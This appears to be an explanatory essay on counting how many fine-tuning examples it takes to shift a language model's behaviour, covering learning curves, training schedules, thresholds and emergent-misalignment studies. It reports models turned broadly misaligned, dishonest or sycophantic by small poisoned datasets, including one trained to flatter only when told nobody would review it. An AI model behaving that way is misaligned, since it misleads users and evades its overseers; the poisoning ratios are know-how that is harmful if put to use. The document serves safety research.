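# Counting the fine-tuning examples it takes to shift a language model's behaviour, and what distorts the count

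## What is being counted, and why anyone counts it

Fine-tuning means training a finished language model further on a comparatively small set of examples to change its responses in some chosen way. Researchers who study how models learn good and bad behaviours often ask how small that set can be. They fine-tune copies of a model on sets of increasing size, test each copy, and record the smallest set at which the new behaviour appears often enough to pass a threshold they chose in advance.

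An experimenter writes 1,000 example conversations in which a chat model flatters users by applauding their bad arguments, and another 1,000 in which it gives careless medical advice. For each behaviour, she trains separate copies of the model on 10, 30, 100, 300 and all 1,000 examples, then tests each copy on questions that were not in its training set. In an invented result, 100 examples are enough to make the model flatter users in half of its test responses, but it takes 1,000 to make it give careless medical advice in half. Factors other than the two behaviours can affect these counts, so the tenfold difference alone doesn't show that the model is ten times easier to push into flattery than into careless medical advice.

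The closest published experiment to this design is in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, where Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. The model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions once a quarter of the set (1,500 examples) was subtly wrong health advice, or once three quarters (4,500) was insecure computer code. The match is inexact because correct examples filled the rest of each set and presumably counteracted the bad ones, and because the team was looking for mild misalignment, in well under half the responses.

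### What happens in training

In supervised fine-tuning, every example pairs a prompt with the response that the trainer wants. The model handles text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next one. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities, so that the wanted response becomes more likely. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual page for a common training tool, gives the quantity to minimise as the negative log-likelihood of the response given the prompt:

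loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the response tokens. The loss is large when the model gives the target response a low probability, and close to zero when it would have written nearly the same thing anyway.

Trainers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, which suits experiments on behaviour because the response is the part that matters. Raschka gives the example of a record with 1,000 prompt tokens and 50 response tokens. If the loss covered all of them, about 95% of its terms would concern the prompt, and the model would mostly learn to imitate the user.

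The training program takes the examples in small groups, called batches. It computes the loss on one batch and changes the weights once, and that single change is an update. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, write it as

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ; B)

where θ stands for the weights, B for the batch, and ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The learning rate η sets how far each update moves the weights. (The optimiser they used, AdamW, also rescales the step, but the formula gives the idea.) An epoch is one full pass over the examples. With 6,000 examples and a batch of four, as in their experiments, one epoch comes to 1,500 updates. A second epoch would make it 3,000 without adding a single new example.

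Many experimenters freeze the original weights and train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, which adds to a weight matrix W a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. If W turns a list of d_in numbers into a list of d_out numbers, then B is d_out × r and A is r × d_in, where the rank r is far smaller than either dimension (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*). In that paper, the adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, had 1.2 million trainable parameters at rank 1 and 74 million at rank 64.

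The recipe is every training choice other than the examples, and published recipes differ a lot. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained rank-32 adapters for one epoch at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, also used rank 32 for some of their test models, but trained for five epochs at 2 × 10⁻⁴, twenty times the rate.

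### From responses to a count

The elicitation rate is the share of a model's sampled responses to a fixed set of test prompts that show the behaviour. To decide which open-ended responses show it, researchers mostly use an LLM judge, a second language model that scores responses against a written rubric. Domingues and colleagues, for instance, draw ten responses to each free-form prompt, and their judges score each response from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment. They keep responses that score above 50 for coherence and count those that score below 30 for alignment as misaligned. Different cut-offs can give different rates for the same set of responses.

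Write r(n) for the elicitation rate after training on n distinct examples. The plot of r(n) against n is the learning curve, with at least one separately trained model behind each point. The examples-to-threshold count, n*, is the smallest n at which the rate reaches a chosen level τ:

n* = min { n : r(n) ≥ τ }

In the invented case above, τ is 0.5 and n* for flattery is 100. Ten examples that the model sees ten times each still count as ten. Some authors, including Kane and colleagues, also use "learning curve" for a plot of behaviour score against training steps within a single run. That plot is different because later steps can reuse earlier examples.

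### Emergent misalignment

Much of the evidence on how many examples it takes to shift a model's behaviour comes from experiments on emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow topic. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. When asked about topics unrelated to code, the resulting model sometimes claimed that AIs should enslave humans or gave plainly illegal advice. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

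Domingues and colleagues define the phenomenon more tightly, requiring that fine-tuning caused the increase, that both the test prompt and the harmful content lie outside the training topic, and that the model's behaviour changed rather than its ability declining. A model that gives bad medical advice after training on bad medical advice doesn't meet this definition, and neither does one that has merely become incoherent. The distinction between in-domain prompts (on the topic of the training examples) and out-of-domain prompts (on other topics) matters for any count because one training set can have a separate n* for each.

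In the GPT-4o experiment, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out coding tasks. Betley and colleagues fixed the size at 6,000 examples, so their results give only censored counts. With the threshold at one half, n* is at most 6,000 for insecure code, the in-domain behaviour, and above 6,000 for broad misalignment, the out-of-domain one. On the newer GPT-4.1 they found misaligned answers in about 50% of cases, which would put the count for broad misalignment near 6,000.

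Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Domingues and colleagues describe it as robust across model families and sizes, citing earlier work. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. So some models may have no n* at any practical dataset size. Intuition is not much of a guide either. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the original result.

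### What people use the count for

A low count may mean that the model already leaned towards the behaviour. A few examples might be enough to bring out a behaviour the model can produce but seldom does, whereas a new one would take more. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) uses bits of information to distinguish elicitation from teaching. Kane and colleagues base an audit for hidden behaviours on a related idea, but they vary the share of weights trained rather than the number of examples.

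Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning often activates abilities the model already has. Gröger and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on 18 models, then replaced each adapter's output with its average, a vector that was the same for every input. Any differences between answers then had to come from the original model. On traits such as answering in a given language or persona, the constant vector kept 88% of the adapter's effect. On arbitrary rules that no model could have known beforehand, such as a letter cipher, it kept 74%. The gap is in the expected direction, but it is smaller than one might hope for in a test that separates existing abilities from new ones. They also did not vary the number of examples, so it is still an inference that few examples can produce the behaviours a constant vector can.

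A second use is to estimate how much stray data would change a model. Companies fine-tune on large collections that nobody has read in full, and some bad examples will get in. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) imitates this by mixing bad medical answers into ordinary instruction-following data at various ratios. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that mixing 1–5% misaligned samples into a clean set was enough to cause substantial dishonesty. In a set of 10,000, that would be 100 to 500 examples. Wang and colleagues first saw misalignment at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Ouyang and colleagues also worked with 6,000 examples and GPT-4o, but their results are hard to use here because their paper contradicts itself. They report in one place that misalignment becomes noticeable only past 75% incorrect data, and in another that harmful outputs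 rise tenfold at 10–25%.

The lowest of these percentages concerns honesty, while the figures from Wang and colleagues concern malicious or illegal content, so averaging them would not give a usable safety margin. Anyone deciding how carefully to clean a dataset first has to say which behaviour would count as damage.

The count also helps in planning data collection. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, use "data efficiency" for the number of examples a task needs to reach a desired level of performance. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30 tasks in fields such as law and medicine, at seven sizes from 50 to 5,000 examples. Performance on some tasks improved with as few as 50 examples, while on others it hardly changed at small sizes and then rose sharply. Accuracy before fine-tuning was a poor predictor of which tasks would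 improve early. The same may not hold for behaviours like flattery, since these tasks had right answers, but if it does, an experimenter could learn something from a count that they couldn't learn by testing the model before fine-tuning.

Using the count this way is awkward, as Je and Raffel point out, because measuring it requires first collecting the data one hoped to avoid collecting. They therefore predict the curve from 32 labelled examples, based on how closely the weight changes that each example would produce align in direction. Their estimate of overall data efficiency was off by 8.6% on average.

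The same planning question comes up when someone wants to undo a bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that insecure code had misaligned and trained it on secure code. After 35 updates with a batch size of four, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%. They report this as 120 examples, though 35 batches of four make 140. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similar result, an apparent and almost immediate reversal of misalignment from a small number of good examples, but traces most of the effect to differences in response length between the datasets. That finding does not overturn the GPT-4o result, but it does mean that a low count needs checking before anyone relies on it.

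### What the count belongs to

Domingues and colleagues observe that a reported misalignment rate depends on the fine-tuning dataset, the model, the training setup and the evaluation. Since n* is the number of examples at which such a rate crosses a threshold, it depends on all four as well. A full statement would be that the rate reached one half at 100 examples for this model, dataset, training setup and evaluation. People usually conclude only that flattery is easy to instil.

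Two experiments on sycophancy show how much the shorter version leaves out. Kane and colleagues first trained a model to be sycophantic only when told that nobody would review its answers. Training it on 450 blatant examples of sycophancy then brought out the behaviour on ordinary prompts. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a model that became sycophantic from neutral data, through a training method that contrasts better and worse responses. It took at least 75,000 examples to match the sycophancy of the reference model. The second figure is more than 160 times the first, but the experiments differ in starting model, examples, training method and target level, so the ratio cannot be a fact about sycophancy itself.

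Two sets of examples on the same topic and of the same size can shift a model's behaviour by very different amounts. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that one selected 5% of a harmful dataset produced misalignment rates of up to 60%, while a different 5% produced only 20%. With a threshold of 50%, only the first selection would count as having shifted the model's behaviour.

Wang and colleagues found that insecure code misaligned GPT-4o less than bad advice did, but they do not attribute this to anything inherent in code. They think the likely reasons are that they generated the two kinds of data differently, and that the code-trained model tends to answer with code, which their grader does not class as misaligned. If they are right, the threefold difference in bad examples between health advice and insecure code may be weak evidence of which subject misaligns the model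 more.

Comparing two behaviours on the same model removes only one source of variation. At least five others can still make one trait look easier to shift than another: the number of passes over the data, the learning rate, the rank of the adapter, the make-up of the examples, and the evaluation.

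## Building the curve for one behaviour

Comparing two behaviours requires a reliable curve for each, so suppose the experimenter from the flattery example starts with flattery alone. She keeps the model, the training recipe and the test prompts fixed, and varies only the number of fine-tuning examples.

### Sizes, subsets and repeats

She would normally choose sizes that grow by a constant ratio, such as 25, 50, 100 and 200, because each extra example tends to matter less as the total grows. In Je and Raffel's study of 30 tasks, 50 examples raised accuracy by 15.5 percentage points on average, 500 raised it by 32, and 5,000 by 41. (They label these figures as raw accuracy, but they are too low for that and match the average gain over the original model.) With equal steps of 500, they would have had no measurements in the first three quarters of the gain.

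*LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025), a database of learning curves for classifiers trained on tabular data, uses a much finer grid. Its training sets start at 16 examples and grow by about 9% at each step, because coarse grids can hide bumps in a curve. Few people could afford to fine-tune a language model at that many sizes. Doubling the size each time is enough to show roughly where the curve crosses the threshold, and the experimenter can add sizes there later.

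The sets should be nested, so that the 25 examples in the smallest set also appear in the set of 50, and so on up. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built nine sets of reasoning examples this way, doubling from 200 to 51,200. If she drew each set independently, the set of 100 might produce more flattery than the set of 50 because it happened to contain better examples, rather than more of them. Luck still matters with nested sets, because an unusually effective example among the first 25 is in every set and can raise the whole curve. She should therefore reshuffle the pool and draw several nested series.

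Training has its own randomness, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of an adapter, and a number called the seed controls it. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) averaged over eight resampled datasets and starting points for each dataset size on a small image task. Changing the data and the seed together, as they did, gives the total spread. To learn how much of that spread comes from the choice of examples, the experimenter would also need to train on the same subset with several seeds.

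Je and Raffel repeated their runs with two more seeds. The median difference in accuracy from the original run was 2.8 points at 50 examples and about one point at 5,000. It was 2.6 points before any fine-tuning, when there was no training for the seed to affect. Much of the difference between seeds at small example counts may therefore come from the evaluation.

Each fine-tuned model and the original model then answer the same test prompts. The original model's rate is the starting rate, r(0). Without r(0), we couldn't tell whether a rate of 12% after 50 examples was a large shift or none at all.

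### Why one long run won't do

It is tempting to train once on the largest set, save the weights after 25, 50 and 100 examples, and score those checkpoints. That would take one run per series instead of one for every size. But most recipes lower the learning rate during a run, on a schedule that depends on the run's planned length. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) gives the popular cosine schedule as

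ηₜ = η_max · [(1 + α)/2 + (1 − α)/2 · cos(πt/T)]

Here t is the number of updates so far, T is the planned total, η_max is the highest rate, and α, usually 0.1, is the fraction of that rate left at the end.

In a single pass over 1,000 examples, the learning rate after the first 100 is still 98% of its maximum, whereas a separate run on the same 100 examples would have brought it down to 10%. The average rate over those 100 examples is also higher, at 99% of the maximum compared with 55%. Both models have seen the same examples, but the checkpoint from the longer run has taken larger steps and missed the small final ones, in which a model usually settles.

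The evidence that this matters comes from pretraining, the much longer first stage in which a model learns from general text. According to *A Multi-Power Law*, treating intermediate steps as finished runs introduces bias, because the learning rate has not fallen far enough. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) cites an earlier finding that a cosine schedule gives the lowest loss only when its length matches the run. A checkpoint taken partway through therefore makes the model look worse than a complete run of that many steps would. The direction of the error is less clear for flattery, because larger steps might raise the rate while the missing final steps might keep it lower.

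*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024), however, recommends using checkpoints to predict pretraining loss, and notes that nobody knew whether differences between schedules were large enough to spoil the estimates. Checkpoints may be fine for a quantity that changes smoothly over a long run, but they are probably less reliable for a count that depends on where a steep curve crosses a threshold.

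One compromise is to hold the learning rate constant and lower it only at the end. According to *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training*, this performs as well as a cosine schedule in pretraining. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) describes lowering the rate over the last 20% of each run, with longer runs continuing from checkpoints of shorter ones. The flattery experimenter could train at a constant rate on 80 examples, save the weights, and lower the rate over the next 20 to get her model for n = 100. She would then return to the saved weights and continue at the constant rate towards 200.

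This saves compute, but all the models in a series share one training history, so an early accident affects every point. It also works only for a single epoch. If the recipe has five, the model for n = 100 must train on its 100 examples five times before it trains on the 101st.

At these sizes, separate runs usually take little enough compute to be the better choice. Kopiczko and colleagues trained each configuration from the original model, with its own schedule. Even with separate runs, a larger set brings more updates if the number of epochs is fixed, which complicates comparisons between sizes.

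### Reading off the count

Suppose the rates, averaged over the repeats, come out at 4%, 12%, 38% and 71% for 25, 50, 100 and 200 examples. With the threshold at 50%, n* lies somewhere above 100 and at or below 200. A straight line between the two points on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same distance, gives an estimate:

n* ≈ n₁ · (n₂/n₁)^((τ − r₁)/(r₂ − r₁))

The subscripts 1 and 2 mark the sizes and rates on either side of the threshold τ. Here n* ≈ 100 × 2^(12/33), or about 129. For a threshold of 30%, the crossing falls between 50 and 100 examples, and n* ≈ 50 × 2^(18/26), or about 81. Neither threshold is more correct, so the experimenter should choose one before seeing the curve.

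A straight line on an ordinary axis would give 136 and 85 instead. The choice of axis makes little difference here because the sizes only double. If the rates of 38% and 71% had come from 100 and 1,000 examples, the logarithmic estimate would be 231 and the ordinary one 427. With a gap that wide, she would do better to train another model at a size between the two than to choose between the estimates.

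Whitney and colleagues define the same quantity for loss. Their ε sample complexity is the smallest n at which the expected loss, averaged over possible draws of the data, falls to a tolerance ε. The experimenter should likewise average the rates at each size before finding the crossing, because some individual series may never cross and would have no count to average. Whitney and colleagues also suggest searching efficiently by repeatedly splitting the interval that contains the crossing and testing inside it. In the flattery case, the experimenter could train a model on 140 examples and use its rate to decide whether to test a larger or smaller number next.

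### Counts outside the tested range

If flattery is still at 30% after 1,000 examples, the largest set, its count at a 50% threshold is censored, meaning we know only that n* > 1,000. Whitney and colleagues report such results in this form. In one experiment, they measured how many labelled images of handwritten digits a small network needed to reduce its loss to 0.1. With 60 images available, they reported "more than 60" for all three ways of representing the images. With up to 31,936 available, one representation needed 3,395, another needed all 31,936, and the third still hadn't reached a loss of 0.1.

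Recording "more than 1,000" as 1,000 biases the mean downwards. Suppose five series of examples give counts of 400, 600, 900, more than 1,000 and more than 1,000. The substitution gives a mean of 780, which is too low, while the median is 900 whatever the last two counts are. Extending the curve beyond the data is also risky. On the Je and Raffel tasks where accuracy rose late, someone who stopped before the rise would have had no warning of it.

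Counts can be censored from below too. If the smallest set, with 25 examples, already takes flattery past the threshold, and the original model was under it, n* is between 1 and 25. Interpolation can't narrow this range, because a logarithmic axis has no place for zero examples, but training on smaller sets can. If the original model was already past the threshold, there is no shift to count.

### Curves that go back down

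Both the search and the interpolation assume that more examples never reduce the behaviour. Yan and colleagues tested a similar assumption on 265 datasets and found that about 14% of learning curves either got worse with more data at some point or broke the usual pattern of diminishing returns. The share was 1.5% for decision trees, 28% for small neural networks and 58% for one type of support vector machine. The percentages don't carry over to language models, because none were tested and the curves measure error on tabular data, but they are a reason to check the assumption.

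To tell a real reversal from noise, Yan and colleagues find the pair of dataset sizes where the result worsens most from the smaller to the larger, and test that worsening across their repeated runs. Because they pick the worst of many pairs, they divide the significance level by the number of pairs. Five dataset sizes make ten pairs, so a 5% level becomes 0.5%. An experimenter with three series will seldom reach that level, so if she finds no significant dip, she can conclude little about whether the curve has one.

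A dip matters because the curve may cross the threshold more than once. For example, the rates might be 12%, 55%, 41% and 71% at 50, 100, 200 and 400 examples. n* is defined as the first crossing, which is at about 92 examples. The last upward crossing is at about 246. If the experimenter assumes that the dip is noise and averages the two middle rates to 48%, she gets a single crossing at about 212.

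Je and Raffel handle dips by carrying forward the best score from any smaller size, reasoning that a practitioner could train on less data. This makes sense when the goal is a good model, but less so for questions about stray data, since a company whose dataset contains 200 bad examples can't choose to have only 100. Carrying the highest rate forward also keeps every reading that is high by chance, which tends to make the count too low. For behaviours, it seems better to report all the crossings and run more series around the dip.

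### How precise the count is

If a behaviour appears in 40–50% of 200 independent responses, sampling error gives a 95% interval of about seven points either way, not counting any mistakes by the judge. The resulting error in n* depends on how steeply the rate rises with the number of examples. In the first flattery example, the rate rises by 33 points between 100 and 200 examples, so seven points correspond to about a fifth of a doubling, and the count of 129 could be anywhere from about 111 to 149. If the rate rose by only 10 points per doubling, the same error would widen the range to 79–209.

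Variation between training runs widens this further. A bootstrap accounts for both. It resamples the nested series and the test prompts with replacement, recomputes the curve and its crossing, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting crossings is the confidence interval. Each series has to be resampled as a whole, because its sizes share examples, and all the responses to a prompt have to stay together, because they resemble each other. Some resampled curves won't reach the threshold, so the upper end of the interval may be only "more than 200". With three series there are only ten ways to resample them, so the interval will be rough.

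Thresholds near the top of a curve give the least precise counts. For example, the count of at least 75,000 in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* is for matching the sycophancy that the full dataset produced. Removing over 70% of the data left the behaviour unaffected, so the curve must be nearly flat over most of its range, and "at least 75,000" is probably as exact as a count at that level can be. A lower target, on the steep part of the curve, would have given a more precise count.

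### Je and Raffel's 30 tasks

Je and Raffel carried out most of this procedure on a large scale, but for tasks, not character traits. Most of their tasks are classification or multiple-choice questions, such as deciding which of 77 intentions a bank customer's query expresses, or whether a medical statement reports a harmful drug reaction.

They trained all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct because adapters can perform worse and are more sensitive to the training recipe. The training sets had 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 examples. Each run lasted at most 500 updates on a cosine learning-rate schedule, and they kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on a small validation set (ten examples at most when the training set had 50). That checkpoint could come before the end of the schedule, and at a different point for each training-set size, so the checkpoint problem may still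 partly affect their curves.

To put the tasks on one scale, they set each task's zero-shot accuracy (its accuracy before fine-tuning) to 0 and its highest attainable accuracy, taken as the higher of human-level performance and the best result they observed, to 1. This greatly magnifies small gains. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, so the full scale covers five percentage points and a two-point difference between seeds takes up 40% of it.

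Their summary of a curve f is the area under it, which they define as

AUC = (1/N) Σ f(n), summed from n = 0 to N, with N = 5,000

An AUC near 1 means the model made nearly all of its gain with very few examples. Unlike n*, the AUC uses every point on the curve and requires no threshold. But it depends on the largest number of examples tested, a property Whitney and colleagues criticise in older measures of the same kind. When Je and Raffel raised that maximum to 10,000 for the 15 tasks with enough data, their main findings barely changed.

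The lowest AUC was 0.165, for BoolQ, and the highest was 0.770, for a task about the order of events in time. The model's zero-shot accuracy was 25% on the event-order task and 20% on a task about tracking objects as people swap them. Its final accuracy was at least 95% on both, but the AUC for the object-tracking task was only 0.256. Across all the tasks, the rank correlation between zero-shot accuracy and AUC was −0.31 (0 means no relationship and ±1 a perfect one).

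### Which axis the area refers to

The formula for the area weights every n equally, as on a linear axis, but Je and Raffel say that their experiments use a base-2 logarithmic axis. For the average gains at their seven sizes, scaled so that the gain at 5,000 examples is 1, the area is about 0.91 on the linear axis and about 0.48 on the logarithmic one.

It also changes what their model of the curve implies. To turn an area back into a curve, they use

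f(x) = x^p, where p = (1 − AUC)/AUC

and x runs from 0 to 1 along the data axis. The area under x^p is 1/(p + 1), which equals the AUC as it should. For an AUC of 0.8, p is 0.25, and the model makes half of its gain at x = 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. On an ordinary axis up to 5,000, that is about 312 examples. On a logarithmic axis it is 5,000^0.0625, or about 1.7 examples.

Their appendix converts x into a number of examples as 2^(x · log N), which is N^x with base-2 logarithms, so the axis is logarithmic and the answer is about two examples. They never trained on fewer than 50, so this figure is an extrapolation.

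On a logarithmic scale from 1 to 5,000, the range from 1 to 50 takes up 46% of the axis, and the area under that part of the curve depends on how one joins the zero-shot score to the first trained model's score. If a task reached its maximum at 50 examples and a straight line joined the two points, its AUC would be 1 − 0.46/2, or 0.770, which is the highest value they report. This suggests that they used straight lines and that their smallest dataset set a ceiling of 0.770. If so, a task that needed five examples would have scored the same as one that needed 50.

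### Predicting the curve from 32 examples

Je and Raffel's method for predicting a curve starts by running the model on up to 2,500 unlabelled examples and finding the 10% on which it is least confident, meaning that it gives the lowest average probability to the words of its own answer. They label 32 of these. For each one they compute the gradient g, which is ∇L for that example alone, using a rank-64 adapter to save memory. They then take the median cosine similarity over all pairs:

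median of (gᵢ · gⱼ) / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖gⱼ‖)

Intuitively, a few examples with similar gradients should have as much effect as many with differing gradients, which partly cancel out. Je and Raffel leave a theoretical explanation to future work.

The similarity had a rank correlation of 0.675 with the measured AUC. They fitted a straight line to 29 tasks, used it to predict the AUC of the thirtieth, and repeated this for each task. The mean error was 0.086, compared with 0.124 when they took the 32 examples at random and 0.133 when they used the model's confidence alone. On ten further tasks the error was 0.109. The correlation was weaker for two other models, from the Mistral and Qwen families, and each needed its own fitted line.

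The 0.086 is the 8.6% error mentioned earlier. It is an error in the area under the curve (AUC), which ranges from 0 to 1, and not in the number of examples. The 30 tasks have an average AUC of about 0.42, and at that AUC the fitted curve reaches half of the gain at about 170 examples. If the AUC is off by 0.086, that number can be as low as 66 or as high as 410.

Even so, the predictions reduced unnecessary labelling. For a target of 80% of human-level performance, labelling all 5,000 examples at the start wasted 3,209 on average. Adding examples in stages wasted none but took four extra training runs. Starting from the predicted size wasted 748 and took one extra run.

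An experimenter could compute the same similarity for 32 examples of flattery, but it's an open question whether it would predict her curve, and there are reasons to doubt it. The method assumes that performance gets close to a known maximum within 5,000 examples. Je and Raffel found larger errors for tasks that level off below that maximum, as a behaviour might. The method also measures confidence by averaging over the words of an answer, which they found less dependable for answers longer than a few words. A flattering reply can run to several paragraphs.

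## Comparing the curves of two behaviours

Suppose the experimenter builds a second curve, for careless medical advice, and finds that flattery reaches a rate of 50% with half as many examples. If she leaves out the threshold and reports only that flattery needs half as many examples, her claim is true only if the ratio is one half at every threshold she could have chosen.

### When one ratio is enough

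Toxicologists have the same problem when they compare the strength of two chemicals. They use relative potency, the ratio of the doses that produce the same average response. Dinse and Umbach (2013), in *Quantifying Relative Potency in Dose-Response Studies*, trace this definition to dilution assays, where one preparation acts like a weaker or stronger solution of the other. If one solution is half as strong as the other, it takes twice as much of it to produce an effect of any size, so one number describes the whole comparison.

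For two behaviours A and B, the corresponding ratio is

ρ(τ) = n*_B(τ) / n*_A(τ)

The ratio ρ of B's example count to A's is the same at every threshold only if r_B(ρn) = r_A(n) for every n. On a logarithmic axis, multiplying n by a constant moves a curve sideways without changing its shape, so the two curves must be parallel, meaning that one is a shifted copy of the other. Ritz, Baty and colleagues (2015), in *Dose-Response Analysis Using R*, a guide to a statistical package for dose-response curves, treat parallelism as a special case and note that the ratio more often changes with the response level.

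There is a physical reason to expect parallel curves with dilutions, but it is hard to think of one for flattery and careless medical advice. For their curves to be parallel, one example of flattery would need to have the same effect as two examples of bad advice at every point on the curve. That may happen, but the experimenter has to check it.

### A pair of curves that changes order

A logistic curve in log₂ n is a convenient model of a behaviour that goes from never to always:

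r(n) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(log₂ n − log₂ m)))

Here m is the midpoint, the number of examples at which the rate is 50%. The slope s is the rise in log-odds, ln(r/(1 − r)), each time the number of examples doubles. Solving for n gives

n*(τ) = m · 2^(L/s), where L = ln(τ/(1 − τ))

Suppose behaviour A has a midpoint of 100 examples and a slope of 2, and behaviour B has a midpoint of 150 and a slope of 0.5. At a 20% threshold, A needs about 62 examples and B about 22, so B looks easier to instil. A looks easier at 50%, where it needs 100 examples and B needs 150, and at 80%, where it needs about 162 and B about 1,025. The ratio of B's count to A's rises from 0.35 to 1.5 to 6.3 across these thresholds.

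The general formula for the ratio is

ρ(τ) = (m_B/m_A) · 2^(L(1/s_B − 1/s_A))

If the slopes are equal, the exponent is zero and the ratio is 1.5 everywhere. Otherwise the curves must cross, in this case at about 87 examples and a rate of 40%. Someone who had only 50 examples would see B at 31% and A at 12%, and might well conclude that B was the behaviour to worry about.

### How often curves cross

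Most of the evidence comes from ordinary classifiers. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, review a comparison of logistic regression with decision trees in which the learning curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets. Logistic regression, the simpler method, did better with little data, and decision trees did better with more. In a comparison of naive Bayes with logistic regression, the curves crossed on 7 of 15 datasets. Viering and Loog also cite two papers suggesting that curves don't cross. The datasets in one may have been too small to reach the crossing point. The other concerns deep learning, which is closer to fine-tuning a language model, and they leave open whether deep learning is an exception.

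When curves cross, early results are a less reliable guide to which candidate will do best. Yan and colleagues tested this with successive halving, which trains every candidate on a little data, drops the worst performers, and repeats with more data for those that remain. The procedure almost always chose the best or the runner-up from five classifiers whose curves seldom crossed, but did so less reliably with five whose curves often crossed. Similarly, an experimenter who screened twenty behaviours at 50 examples each, and studied only those that had already shifted, could miss behaviours that would overtake them with more examples.

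These comparisons test two learning methods on one dataset, whereas the experimenter has one method and two behaviours. The closest evidence is Je and Raffel's table of 30 tasks for a single model and recipe. On a task of spotting duplicate questions, the model's accuracy was 76% before fine-tuning and at best 86% afterwards. On recognising digits drawn in text characters, it rose from 9% to 94%. The digit curve starts below the other and ends above it, so they must cross. The model needs no examples to reach 70% on duplicate questions, but it reaches 90% only on the digit task. Yet the two tasks have nearly the same area under the normalised curve, 0.381 and 0.397.

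The threefold difference between insecure code and bad health advice in the GPT-4o experiment by Wang and colleagues applies to one low level of misalignment. The difference may not be threefold at a misalignment rate of one half.

### Starting rates and ceilings

The logistic curve above starts at 0% and ends at 100%. Real behaviours often do neither, and unequal starting rates or ceilings are enough to make the ratio vary even when the slopes match. According to *Comparison of null models for combination drug therapy*, S-shaped curves of this family have a constant potency ratio exactly when both their slopes and their maximal effects coincide. (That condition takes for granted that both start from zero effect.)

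Toxicologists allow for a starting rate with a background term. *Correlation of In Vivo Versus In Vitro Benchmark Doses (BMDs)*, which includes data on how many animals develop tumours, uses a formula of the form

r(n) = a + (1 − a) · F(n)

where a is the background rate and F is a logistic curve from 0 to 1. In terms of behaviour, a share a of the responses would show flattery anyway, and training can only convert the rest.

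Suppose two traits have the same F, with a midpoint of 100 examples and a slope of 1, but one starts at 0% and the other at 15%. To reach 50%, training has to convert half of the responses for the first trait, which takes 100 examples. For the second, it has to convert only 41% of the responses that don't already show the trait, which takes 78. The counts are 38 and 15 at a 20% threshold, and 261 and 226 at an 80% threshold. Because of its higher starting rate, the second trait looks 2.6 times as easy to train at the 20% threshold but only 1.2 times as easy at the 80% threshold, although training acts on both in the same way.

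A low ceiling has the opposite effect. If the trait that starts at 0% levels off at 60%, it needs 305 examples to reach 50% and never reaches 70%, so there is no ratio to report at a 70% threshold. Collecting more examples won't help, but changing the judge might, since a strict rubric can lower the measured rate. *Additive Dose Response Models* describes the same problem with drugs, where some doses of one have no equivalent dose of the other if their curves level off at different heights.

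### Four ways to set the threshold

An experimenter can keep an absolute threshold or adjust it for each trait's starting and final elicitation rates. The table gives invented rates for three traits.

| Training examples | 0 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 30% | 35% | 44% | 58% | 74% | 84% |
| Overconfidence | 10% | 14% | 22% | 46% | 80% | 94% |
| Careless medical advice | 2% | 12% | 20% | 28% | 37% | 42% |

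Interpolating on a logarithmic axis, as before, gives these counts:

| Threshold | Flattery | Overconfidence | Careless medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of 50% | 135 | 217 | more than 800 |
| Gain of 30 points over the starting rate | 218 | 168 | 272 |
| Half of the gain made by 800 examples | 190 | 226 | 119 |
| Log-odds 2 above the starting value | 459 | 195 | 55 |

The four rows put the traits in four different orders, and each trait comes first at least once and last at least once.

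An absolute threshold is the right choice when the question is what users would see. A company worried about stray data cares whether its model flatters users half the time, and a starting rate of 30% makes no difference to those users. Ritz and colleagues also consider absolute levels usually more relevant for yes-or-no responses, which an elicitation rate summarises. But with an absolute threshold, a low count may reflect only a high starting rate.

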